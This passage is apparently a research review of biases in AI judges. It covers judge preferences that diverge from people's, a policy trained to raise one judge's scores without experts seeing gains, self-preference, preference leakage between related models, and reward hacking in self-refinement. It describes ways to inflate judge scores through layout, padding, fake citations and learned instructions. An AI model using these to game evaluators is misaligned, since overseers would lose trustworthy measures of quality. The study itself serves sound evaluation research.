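Wedgwood and colleagues wanted to find preferences that nobody had thought to look for. Testing a list of 29 properties can only reveal the weights of those 29. They collected 27,734 pairs of responses from three datasets of human preferences, leaving out prompts with a single correct answer. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash then chose the better response in each pair.

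To find the properties, they turned every response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one embedding in each pair from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to describe each difference using a few features from a fixed set of 32. They had GPT-5.1 write a description of each feature based on its five most extreme examples, and used another model to check whether the description fitted 100 new examples. Eighteen of the 32 descriptions passed.

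The researchers measured the effect of each feature with a logistic regression that also includes the difference in length. For a given pair, the effect is

logistic(α + β + γx) − logistic(α + γx)

where x is the difference in length, γ is the effect of length, β is the effect of the feature and α is a constant. Averaging over all pairs in which the feature is active gives the change in win rate when the feature favors one response instead of the other, at the same difference in length. Comparing this number between a judge and people gives an entry in the judge's divergence profile.

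Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 were both about six points less favorable than people toward responses that fulfilled harmful or inappropriate requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the only judge to mark down responses that took a personal stance without a disclaimer about being an AI. All three judges rewarded empathy more than people did. People and judges both preferred responses about emotions to ones about personal growth and resilience, but the judges' preference was at least seven points stronger.

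These features explain only part of how the judges choose. Wedgwood and colleagues found that the full set predicted a judge's verdicts with a score of 0.61 to 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Features derived from a neural network trained directly on the verdicts reached 0.81 to 0.84, but at most six of them had descriptions that passed the check. Much of a current judge's profile can therefore be measured but not easily described, and a training process that optimizes the judge's score doesn't need a description.

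The same study found larger gaps on advice from Reddit, where GPT-5.1 was the only judge. On questions about academic life, people tended to prefer short, informal comments, while GPT-5.1 preferred long, formal ones. On legal questions, GPT-5.1 favored advice to clarify the facts and use formal procedures over self-help measures such as surveillance or lawsuits, about 16 points more than Reddit users did.

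It is unclear how reliable these results are. GPT-5.1 agreed with Reddit users only about 30% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Reddit users also gave high ratings to automated replies that pointed to outside resources. Forum votes probably reflect more than the quality of the advice, so some of the disagreement may come from the votes rather than the judge.

### How far profiles differ between judges

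The paper reporting the 2024 manipulation experiments compared the profiles of its 32 models by correlating their weights. The average correlation was 0.83 among models with fewer than 14 billion parameters, 0.88 among those with more than 30 billion, and 0.74 between the two groups. Belonging to the same model family made no difference. The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant changed the weights little, with one exception, but it made the models far more decisive in their choices.

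The average correlation among Cao and colleagues' newer judges is lower, at 0.61, perhaps partly because the study's longer list of attributes leaves more room for judges to differ. Wedgwood and colleagues' three judges agreed with one another on about 82% of pairs and with people on about 70%, so current judges share some preferences that people don't have.

Profiles also change with the task and with the people in the comparison. The 2024 team found that people liked having their opinions supported, while GPT-4 Turbo put more weight on correcting mistakes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* reports nearly the reverse: judges chose the sycophantic response about 75% to 85% of the time, and people about half the time. One possible reason is that the Chatbot Arena visitors in the 2024 study wrote the prompts themselves, so agreement flattered them personally. Judges tended to mark down emotional wording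 in Ye and colleagues' factual and mathematical answers, but they favored empathy in the open-ended conversations that Wedgwood and colleagues studied.

A developer can't infer a judge's preferences from how the same model writes. *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (2024) found that models' preferences were closer to people's when the models evaluated text than when they generated it.

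*Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026) tested how much these differences matter to someone trying to raise a score. The researchers made stylistic edits to answers that were already good and submitted them to five judges: o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 235B. Scores rose by 1 to 2 points on a 9-point scale. All five judges favored longer answers, but their other preferences often conflicted, so an edit that raised one judge's score could lower another's.

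An answer tuned to one judge usually failed to raise the score from a different one. This is consistent with the high agreement among Wedgwood and colleagues' judges, because those judges compared ordinary responses, which differ in many qualities that most judges favor. Repeated edits aimed at a single judge can exploit preferences that others lack.

Weak transfer suggests that much of each gain came from matching the judge's particular preferences rather than from general improvement, since a clearly better answer should score higher with most judges. This evidence is indirect, because different judges could also detect different real improvements. The researchers used a language model to check that the edited answers kept their meaning, and most scored above 90% for similarity. But when two answers mean the same thing, people can still prefer the one that is easier to read. Without human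 ratings of the edited answers, it is impossible to tell how much of the 1 to 2 point gain was inflation.

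## Training instructions on a judge's scores, with human ratings as a check

Few of the experiments so far had both a judge and people rate the same tuned responses. One that did is *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, in which Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained one language model to write instructions that would raise another model's MT-Bench score. They then asked experts to grade the resulting answers on the judge's ten-point scale. The judge's average score rose by 0.64 points, while the experts' average rose by 0.02.

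### A model that learns to write instructions

The experiment uses three models. A small model reads a question and writes instructions for answering it. A second model, the candidate, receives the question with those instructions and writes an answer. A third model, the judge, grades the answer pointwise from 1 to 10.

Only the first model learns, so it is the policy here. For each training question it writes two sets of instructions, the candidate answers once under each, and the judge grades both answers. Training then makes the policy more likely to write the instructions that led to the higher grade, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original way of writing. The quantity it maximizes is

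E[ R(q, c) ]

where q is a question, c is the candidate's answer, R is the judge's grade, and E is the average over questions, instructions and answers. The judge never sees the instructions, and nothing in the reward requires them to make sense to a human reader.

The 2024 experiments with system messages began by measuring a judge's preferences, but this method skips that step. The policy learns by trial and error which instructions raise the judge's scores, so it could exploit preferences that no list of properties contains. Because the candidate stays unchanged, the method also works on a model that a developer can use but not retrain.

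Alazraki and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of three candidates: Cohere's Command R7B, its larger Command R, and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. All the training used Cohere's Command R+ as the judge and questions from UltraFeedback, a public collection. They then tested the candidates on MT-Bench, which calls for 160 replies.

### How experts rated Command R7B's answers

The experts were machine-learning specialists who did not know which answers came from the altered setup. Their guidelines were to consider both correctness and overall quality. They gave each answer a label of Poor, Fair or Good and a grade out of 10.

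| Command R7B | Usual answers | With trained instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's average score | 7.29 | 7.93 |
| Experts' average rating | 6.22 | 6.24 |
| Labeled Good | 118 | 113 |
| Labeled Fair | 50 | 54 |
| Labeled Poor | 72 | 73 |

From the start, the judge scored answers about a point higher than the experts did. The gap grew to 1.7 points for answers written under trained instructions. This affects how models rank, whereas a constant gap would not. With trained instructions, Command R7B scored higher than the much larger Command R did without any (7.83).

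The experts agreed fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.78, but the paper gives no margin of error for their averages. If individual ratings were independent and had an assumed standard deviation of 2.5 points, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.45 points either way. The ratings would then be hard to reconcile with a real improvement of 0.64, but an improvement of 0.2 or 0.3 could have gone undetected.

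Showing that people see no difference requires an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is smaller than a chosen margin. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) applied one to answers with markers such as an appeal to authority or a claim of popularity, and three graduate students' quality ratings shifted by less than 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Alazraki and colleagues' evidence is weaker, but it concerns a more realistic kind of tuning.

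The judge's gain was also very uneven across subjects. The table shows the change in its score for each candidate.

| Subject | Command R7B | Command R | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | +3.08 | +1.17 | −0.25 |
| Coding | +1.16 | +0.41 | −0.21 |
| Reasoning | +0.64 | +0.71 | +1.45 |
| Roleplay | +0.16 | +0.15 | +0.10 |
| Science and engineering | +0.12 | +0.04 | +0.11 |
| Humanities | +0.04 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
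| Writing | −0.02 | +0.10 | +0.04 |
| Extracting information | −0.06 | +0.19 | +0.05 |
| Overall | +0.64 | +0.35 | +0.16 |

Math accounts for about 60% of Command R7B's overall gain, and math, coding and reasoning together account for about 95%. In the other five subjects, its usual answers already scored around 8.5 or more, which left little to gain. So the gain, whether or not it is inflation, is concentrated in the subjects where answers are most clearly right or wrong.

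### Correct answers and clear layout

Accuracy on math and reasoning questions stayed essentially the same under trained instructions, even though the judge's math score rose from 3.43 to 6.51. The judge grades these answers against a correct one, so a rise that large should mean that many more were right. Alazraki and colleagues checked by automatically comparing final answers with the correct ones. Across the three candidates, accuracy was 45.9% for the usual answers and 44.2% for those written under trained instructions. MT-Bench has 40 such replies per model, so the drop is about two replies in 120.

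A judge can have good reasons to raise a grade when the final answer is still wrong. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) points out that grading a solution against a reference also involves assessing its logic, noting missing steps and deciding on partial credit. A solution with a sound method and one arithmetic error deserves a higher grade than a wild guess. But if the experts had seen the same improvement in the math answers as the judge did, this alone would have raised their overall average by nearly 0.4 points, and the average rose by only 0.02. This is evidence against the explanation that the math solutions improved in these ways. It isn't conclusive, given the likely margin of error, and the paper reporting the experts' ratings does not break them down by subject.

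Alazraki and colleagues suggest that layout alone may explain the higher scores. With trained instructions, the candidates tended to split their reasoning into paragraphs with explanatory headers. One of the paper's examples asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The correct answer is 3. Command R7B's usual response works through a formula and gets 7. With trained instructions, the model sets out numbered steps, each under its own label, and gets 10.

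Testing the idea would require changing the layout of the answers but not their words, which Alazraki and colleagues did not do. A researcher could add headers and paragraph breaks to the usual answers and remove them from the answers written under trained instructions, then have the judge and the experts grade all four versions. If layout is the whole cause, the usual answers should gain about 0.64 points and the others should lose as much. Any gain that remained after the removal would have to come from something else, such as the order of the steps or the amount of explanation.

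Two later studies come close. In one, Soumik showed two people and five judges 30 pairs of answers. Each pair had the same content, once in plain prose and once in markdown, the simple code that produces headings, lists and bold text. The people chose the markdown version 57% of the time and agreed with each other barely more often than chance. Four of the judges chose it almost every time, while the choices of the fifth, GPT-4o, were close to the people's. This is good evidence that many judges overvalue formatting, but small differences tend to count for more in pairwise comparisons like these.

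*VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) used pointwise scores and found that when GPT-4 rewrote answers with richer formatting, the average score from a panel of judges moved by 0.51 points on a ten-point scale, which is similar to Command R7B's gain. However, the figure counts shifts in both directions, and some of the rewrites also rephrased or expanded the original answer.

People also appear to respond to layout. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyzed 137,113 votes from a French website where people compare chatbots. A difference of one standard deviation in the use of bold text was associated with 19% higher odds of winning, after adjusting for which models were competing and for other formatting. Nobody varied the formatting on purpose, so the study can't show that bold text caused the wins. Experts whose guidelines mention correctness may well be less swayed by formatting than casual voters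 are, so a different group of raters might have given Command R7B's new answers some credit.

The layout explanation also fits the Command models better than it fits Llama. The policies trained for the two Command models wrote readable advice about how to structure an answer, while the policy trained for Llama wrote repetitive text that hardly made sense. A version of that policy that never saw the question produced what looked like meaningless strings of characters. Random strings of the same length did not raise Llama's scores, but these outputs did, so something in them changes how Llama answers, though nobody could tell what by reading them.

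At least for Command R7B, most of the gain does not depend on the particular question. When Alazraki and colleagues trained a policy without showing it the questions, the model still scored 7.76, keeping nearly three-quarters of the full gain. The policy had learned a general way of answering that the judge scores highly.

### Smaller gains for stronger models

The judge's score rose by 0.35 points for Command R, from 7.83 to 8.18, and by 0.16 for Llama, from 8.06 to 8.22. A model that starts higher has less room to improve, but this explains only part of the difference. Command R7B closed 24% of the gap between its usual score and a perfect 10, while Command R closed 16% and Llama 8%.

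These results don't establish that stronger models' scores are harder to inflate. The researchers chose their training settings on Command R7B and reused them for the other two models, and they expect that separate tuning would have raised those models' scores further. Llama is also the only candidate from a different company than the judge.

The gains for the stronger models are also less certain. The paper's 95% confidence intervals exclude zero for all three candidates, but Llama's runs from 0.02 to 0.59. Llama's whole gain came from reasoning, a category of 20 replies, while its math and coding scores fell. The policy trained for Command R7B raised Llama's score to 8.21, almost exactly as much as Llama's own policy did, so training on Llama seems to have added very little. With the policy trained for Llama, Command R7B scored only 7.40.

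People rated answers only from the candidate whose score rose most, not from these two models. The accuracy check averages results across all three candidates, so more mistakes elsewhere could hide an improvement in Llama's reasoning. It is therefore unclear whether the gains of 0.35 and 0.16 are inflation.

### Transfer to other judges

Three judges not used in training also graded Command R7B's answers. The table includes four cruder ways of altering a finished answer, which Alazraki and colleagues took from Ye and colleagues.

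| Command R7B's answers | Command R+ (training judge) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 7.29 | 7.58 | 6.40 | 9.02 |
| With trained instructions | 7.93 | 8.07 | 6.71 | 9.44 |
| Padded | 7.31 | 7.36 | 5.61 | 8.74 |
| Fake book citation added | 7.40 | 7.48 | 5.92 | 8.92 |
| Claim that most people approve | 7.32 | 7.47 | 6.25 | 8.79 |
| Draft followed by a polished version | 7.61 | 7.71 | 6.39 | 9.18 |

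The trained instructions raised the scores from every judge. The gains with the three new judges were 0.49, 0.31 and 0.42 points, roughly half to three-quarters of the gain with the training judge. *Turning Bias into Bugs* found much weaker transfer, perhaps because it edited answers one at a time. A policy that must raise scores on thousands of different questions is more likely to learn preferences that many judges share.

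Some researchers treat strong transfer to other judges as a sign of real improvement, but it is weak evidence without human ratings, because Command R7B's inflated answers would have passed the same check. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025), which describes a method for improving prompts with a judge's help, had judges from other model families rescore its outputs. The method kept its lead over a rival under every judge, and the researchers took this as a sign that the lead was not merely an artifact of the original judge. They also ran a small study with people.

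Shin and Sala give a mathematical reason for this. Suppose a panel of judges scores a response according to

x = u · q + v · c

where x is the list of scores, q is the quality of the response and c is something irrelevant to quality, such as its layout. The lists u and v describe how strongly each judge reacts to q and to c. If q and c vary independently and to the same degree, and u and v are equally large and perpendicular, then exchanging the two leaves the overall pattern of scores unchanged. Even an unlimited number of scores could not reveal which of the two was quality. Answering that takes pairs of responses that differ only in c, or information from outside the panel. In the experiment with Command R7B, the experts supplied that information.

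The evidence of transfer is weaker on Arena-Hard, which compares responses in pairs, and no people rated the answers. The trained instructions raised Command R7B's score from 58.3 to 61.8 out of 100 with the training judge, and from 27.6 to 28.8 with GPT-4, the benchmark's usual judge at the time. Alazraki and colleagues acknowledge that the 1.2-point gain with GPT-4 falls within the variation between repeated runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.8.

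### Why padding failed

Padding barely changed Command R7B's score with the training judge and lowered it with the other three judges, by as much as 0.79 points with GPT-4o-mini. This seems to conflict with the AlpacaEval result, where asking for detail raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate.

The scoring method is probably part of the explanation. A pointwise judge scores the padded answer without a shorter one to compare it with, and Tripathi and colleagues found that wordier rewrites swayed pointwise scores far less often than pairwise verdicts.

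But the answers also differ, because here the model stretched a finished answer instead of writing a more detailed one from the start, and its prompt was designed to add length without necessarily adding quality. GPT-4 Turbo also marked down repeated text in the pairwise comparisons by Hu and colleagues, so these padded answers might have failed there too. To separate the two explanations, a judge would have to assess the same padded answers both ways.

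Command R7B's average stayed flat at 7.31, but its scores in individual categories rose and fell. Padding raised its score from 6.33 to 6.99 in coding and from 3.43 to 3.88 in math. It lowered the score from 8.47 to 7.98 in information extraction, where the user usually wants a specific item and extra words get in the way.

Pointwise scoring therefore offered some protection against padding, but much less against a policy that could try many approaches and keep whatever worked. Showing a draft before a polished version was the only crude edit that raised the score with more than one judge. That edit is easy to spot, but people looking for altered answers rarely identified those written under trained instructions.

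All the judges and candidates in this experiment date from 2024 or earlier. Newer judges may be better at noticing a wrong answer beneath clear headings, although Soumik's test found a strong preference for markdown in the more recent Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The policies also learned from a single judge, because querying several would have made training slower and more expensive. Alazraki and colleagues expect that a panel of judges might improve transfer. A panel might also make inflation harder, if the judges' individual biases cancel out and the policy has to improve the answers to score well with all of them. But if the judges all favor tidy layout, the panel would still reward it.

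## Judges that grade writing from their own model family

In Alazraki and colleagues' experiment, the judge and two of the three models it graded came from Cohere. Such overlap is common because developers tend to use the same few strong models both to judge answers and to write training data. If a judge favors text from its own family, a model can gain points from its origins alone. The narrowest form of this bias is self-preference, in which a judge favors its own text more than the text's quality warrants.

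### Self-preference and self-recognition

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) investigated whether judges favor their own text because they recognize it. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small Llama 2 model summarize 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. They then showed each model pairs of summaries, one its own and one by another model or a person, and asked in separate prompts which was better and which the model had written. The researchers ran every comparison with the summaries in both orders and averaged the model's confidence.

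GPT-4, GPT-3.5, and Llama 2 all tended to favor their own summaries. GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from the others with 73.5% accuracy, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90% after training on 500 examples. Among the trained versions, models that were better at recognizing their own summaries also preferred them more strongly.

Nobody collected human ratings of these summaries. The evidence for bias is that two models gave incompatible judgments of the same pair. For example, if GPT-4 gave its own summary a 70% chance of being better and GPT-3.5 gave its own 55%, the total would be 125%, so at least one model would be overrating its own summary. The actual figures also totaled more than 100%, but the total doesn't show which model overrated its summary or how far either model's judgments were from people's.

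The link between self-recognition and self-preference is also uncertain. Training made the models more confident in pairwise choices generally, and models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same relationship between the two measures. The researchers consider this a sign that the training procedure did not distort the result, but a common cause could also be affecting both measures. When the researchers swapped the labels on the XSUM summaries, both GPT models preferred the summary that carried their name, whoever had written it. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail or with Llama 2.

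### Preference leakage

A developer may be able to benefit from a judge's self-preference by training a model on the judge's text, without submitting that text itself. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave this name to the inflation of a model's scores when the judge is related to the model that wrote the scored model's training data. The judge and the data-writing model can be the same model, one can be derived from the other by further training or by learning from its outputs, or they can be different members of one family, such as two versions of GPT.

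In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The researchers trained copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, to imitate each set of answers. They started from raw versions, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants, so that earlier training on other models' answers would not affect the results. The three models that wrote the answers then judged the trained copies, called students, against each other in pairs on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

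The preference leakage score for students i and j is

½ · [ (W_ii − A_i) / A_i + (W_jj − A_j) / A_j ]

where W_ii is the win rate of student i when its own teacher is the judge, and A_i is the average of its win rates with the two teachers as judges. The terms for j work the same way. Suppose that GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student 60% of the time when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini judges. Its average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is a fifth above that. Gemini favors its own student by the same proportion, so the score is 20%.

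When two students are evenly matched, the score equals the gap between the win rates that the two judges give a student, here 20 points. The same gap produces a higher score when one student is stronger. If the two judges gave GPT-4o's student win rates of 80% and 60%, the score would be 23.8%.

| Student | Teachers and judges | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7% | 18.4% |
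| Mistral 7B | Llama and Gemini | 13.1% | 19.8% |
| Mistral 7B | GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5% | 1.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | GPT-4o and Gemini | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama and Gemini | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | GPT-4o and Llama | 1.0% | 2.3% |

Li and colleagues conclude that leakage is widespread, but every large score in the table involves Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama hardly favored their own students over each other's, perhaps because the two models judge or write in similar ways. When GPT-4o is the judge, a model trained on Llama's answers might therefore score about as well as one trained on GPT-4o's.

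The researchers varied the relationship between teacher and judge for one pairing, the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. These are the average scores over both benchmarks:

| Relationship between teacher and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher trained on the judge's answers, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Teacher trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
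| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the inheritance rows, a Mistral model that had learned from the judge wrote the training data for a fresh Mistral model. The judge's preferences were almost unchanged after this extra step. In the "same series" row, GPT-4o was the teacher and GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval's usual judge, did the grading. This is probably the most common situation in practice. Little of the effect remained when the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro were the judges.

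The score also depends on how the student learns from the teacher. Imitating the teacher's answers gave the 23.6% score. When the teachers only chose between pairs of existing answers and the students trained on those choices with DPO, the score fell to 5.2%. Showing a model four of the teacher's answers as examples in the prompt, without training, gave −2.7%. Mixing the teacher's answers with text from people or other models reduced the effect in proportion, but no share of the teacher's answers was small enough to eliminate it.

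Recognition does not explain these results well. When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify their own students' answers, the judges did about as well as guessing. A small classifier trained to tell three students' answers apart was right 82.4% of the time, so the answers did carry traces of their teachers. To find out which traces matter, the researchers had another model rewrite the answers to remove distinctive style, formatting or wording while keeping the meaning. For the GPT-4o and Gemini students, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% without the style, 9.8% without the formatting and 11.2% without the wording. The drops were smaller for the Llama and Gemini students, from 18.8% to between 14.5% and 18.2%. Some of the decline may come from the rewriting itself, since passing all the answers through one model makes them more alike.

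### Whether the favored answers are better

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. The leakage score partly accounts for this possibility, because both judges grade the same answers and a real difference in quality should affect both verdicts. But the score can't show which judge is wrong without correct answers or human preferences to compare against.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had eleven judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, general knowledge and programming questions with checkable answers. On math questions that only one of the two models had answered correctly, Qwen2.5 72B was right 96.6% of the times it chose its own answer, so most of its self-preference was deserved. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time. Both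 figures can be true because its own answer was seldom the wrong one.

Those mistakes need not come from favoritism. A model that gets a question wrong may be unable to recognize the correct answer, whoever wrote the wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If s is the probability that the judge votes for an answer over the better one, the effect of authorship is

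s(own wrong answer) − s(another model's wrong answer)

On tasks without a checkable answer, "wrong" means that other language models, serving as the standard, preferred the competing answer. The researchers reran four earlier studies with this comparison, including Panickssery and colleagues' summaries. Some of the results were:

| Judge | Task | Votes for its own worse answer | Excess over another model's |
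|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | CNN/DailyMail summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |
| GPT-3.5 | CNN/DailyMail summaries | 46.8% | −22.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | 35.5% | +0.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | General knowledge | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | General knowledge | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 points |

The two GPT models were less likely to vote for a worse summary when it was their own than when it was another model's, which undermines the best-known demonstration of self-preference. The large Llama and Qwen models still showed a substantial bias, though the last row is based on only 20 questions.

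On average, the comparison accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference in the original measurements. This figure is less decisive than it sounds because the original measure counted every vote for the judge's own worse answer, so a judge choosing at random would have scored 50% without any bias. Much of the 89.6% comes from correcting for that. The test also measures only favoritism toward the judge's own text, not toward text from related models or models trained on the judge's outputs.

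A standard of quality is harder to choose for open-ended answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as its standard. These models may share some of the biases under study, and a judge that disagrees with them might still agree with people.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings instead. Nine models answered 596 prompts, and three trained people rated every answer on qualities such as completeness, correctness and helpfulness. The same nine models then acted as judges. The researchers fitted a regression that, leaving out a few constants, has the form

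judge's score = δ + β · (human score) + γ · (own answer) + λ · (relative's answer)

Here δ accounts for how lenient or strict the judge is, and β for how closely it follows human ratings. The bonus for the judge's own answers is γ, and the bonus for its family's answers is λ. Both were positive for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so these judges scored their own and their families' answers higher than human ratings would predict. Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower. The human raters often agreed exactly, but mainly because most answers earned high marks. After adjusting for chance, their agreement was low (0.28, where 1 is perfect), so the ratings are a rough control for quality.

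The strongest evidence on judges that grade writing from their own model family comes from *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026). Judges from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families made 9,312 judgments comparing answers from all four families, and no judge graded its own text.

Their results show that differences in answer quality can look like bias or hide it. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available support in their comparisons and gave the other families' answers 46.0% on average, a difference of 16 points. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7% and the others 50.1%. In each case, the other three judges provide a baseline. They gave Qwen's answers 54.4% and Yi's 42.1%, so Qwen and Yi each favored their own family by 7.6 points relative to the other judges. The figure was 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama, and the average across all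 four was 6.7.

To check quality independently, two people with graduate-level training compared answers without knowing their source. On the 248 comparisons where they agreed, a same-family judge raised an answer's odds of winning by about 45%. Adjusting for the human verdicts left this almost unchanged, at 47%. Agreement between the two people was moderate, so their verdicts may have missed some differences in quality, but human preference does not seem to explain the family advantage.

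The average preference of 6.7 points is enough to matter on a leaderboard. Awuni and colleagues note that it exceeds eight of the nine gaps between adjacent models in a snapshot of AlpacaEval's top ten, although their judges and prompts differ from AlpacaEval's. The true preference may be larger, because swapping the order of the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of comparisons, and the researchers counted these as ties, which hides any family preference in them.

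Judges may favor text from their own family partly because it is more predictable to them. A language model assigns a probability to each successive token (a word or part of a word), and text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable per token as other text. Adjusting for predictability cut the estimated family effect by 61%. This is only a correlation, but it fits the finding that judges favor their students without being able to identify them, since a judge could favor predictable text without identifying its source.

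Li and colleagues also compared GPT-4's verdicts with people's, using human-labeled pairs in which one response came from a model they class as GPT-4's student, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. They measured how often GPT-4 chose the student's response when people preferred the other, minus how often it made the opposite mistake. The difference was 17.8 points, and adjusting GPT-4's scores with a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3. This is the closest test of whether preference leakage inflates scores relative to human preference, but it didn't include an unrelated judge for comparison. Another of GPT-4's preferences, such as one for clear answers, could therefore account for some of the difference.

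### Authorship labels in current models

Most of these judges, including the four families in the 2026 study, date from 2024 or earlier. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. To separate authorship from style, they had each model pick 20 story elements, such as an event or a character, from 200 ready-made sentences instead of writing its own. The ten models then rated all the selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities.

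Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 favored its own by more than a point, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After the researchers adjusted for selection quality and judge strictness, the average self-preference was 0.003 points without two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks, and 0.18 with them.

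Current models may still favor their own writing. The selections contained no writing by any of the models, so the experiment removed the style and formatting that seem to account for much of preference leakage. It shows that a model's characteristic choices of content were not enough on their own to produce this preference.

Labels still affected scores. When the prompt described a selection as "your own selection," judges scored it 0.43 points higher on average than when the prompt attributed it to another language model. The true source made no difference, but this finding is not very informative because the researchers had matched the selections on each judge's own unlabeled scores. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, but in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 mostly raised its scores for selections labeled as its own, GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for selections labeled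 as another model's, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did both.

The effect was smaller on full research proposals, about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for overall quality. It reversed for feasibility, where judges rated proposals under their own label slightly lower. Public benchmarks usually hide who wrote each answer, so these labels matter most in systems where a model evaluates and improves its own work.

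### One model as writer and grader

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, studied a system in which one copy of a model graded a college application essay and suggested improvements, and another copy revised it. The two copies repeated this five times. No training took place, so any reward hacking had to arise within the conversation.

The researchers started with 23 personal essays written by people. The writer and the judge could each see either one or three earlier rounds, so each essay had four combinations, making 92 sequences of revisions per model. The researchers ran the experiment once with GPT-3.5 in both roles and once with GPT-4 in both. The judge followed a rubric covering grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style, and also gave an overall score from 1 to 10.

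Twenty-three people with a background in the humanities graded the essays with the same rubric. Three of them rated each essay, and nobody saw two versions from the same sequence. A separate copy of the model also graded each version individually, without access to the conversation that had produced it.

GPT-3.5 and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. As the revisions went on, the judge in the conversation gave much higher scores than people did. In the final round, people's scores fell while the judge's stayed high. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. The revisions therefore improved the essays in that respect, but the judge also gave them credit for depth, detail and style that people did not find.

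With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still too high, but human raters' scores also rose in the later rounds. This suggests that a more capable model is less prone to the problem, although two models are too few to establish a trend.

The copy of GPT-3.5 that saw only the essay gave scores close to the human ones. It had the same rubric and the same underlying model as the judge in the conversation, so GPT-3.5's general preferences cannot explain the gap. Something in the conversation must have changed how that judge graded, which sets the study apart from the other cases of inflation.

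The gap between the judge's scores and people's appeared when writer and judge each saw one earlier round, and it grew when each saw three. It was no longer statistically significant when one saw three rounds and the other saw one, so the amount of history alone does not explain it. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both copies of the model to misread the rubric in the same way, so the writer makes the changes that the judge wrongly rewards.

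The judge may also be giving credit for following its advice. That would explain why a copy with no memory of the advice gave lower scores. But scores should then be inflated whenever the judge can see earlier rounds, even when the writer sees fewer of them. With only 23 essays per combination, the experiment could have missed a moderate gap in that last case, so it does not rule this explanation out.

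Pan and colleagues also cannot show that using one model as both writer and judge caused the inflation, because they never paired a writer with a judge from another model family. If the inflation persisted with an unrelated judge, the cause would be the shared conversation rather than the shared model.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, so these results are mainly of historical interest. The label experiment by Chae and colleagues is relevant to newer models, since a model that revises its own work in one conversation can usually identify its own text. But a label adds a roughly fixed bonus, whereas the gap between GPT-3.5's scores and people's grew over several rounds, and GPT-3.5's prompts did not reveal that the writer was a language model. Testing whether the gap also grows with current models would require a similar experiment, with human ratings of every version and an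 unrelated judge for comparison.

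## Preference-tuned models that gained in style but not in substance

Researchers can check a judge's scores by collecting human ratings or by testing the model on questions with known answers. The second check is especially useful for preference tuning, the stage of training in which a model that can already hold a conversation learns from pairs of responses, one marked as better. Developers often report the result of this training as a rise in a judge's score, and some take that as evidence of better reasoning, accuracy or safety.

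*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the judge's score and these abilities rise together. In the clearest case, preference tuning more than doubled a model's Arena-Hard score while its knowledge score fell.

### How SOS-Bench measures substance

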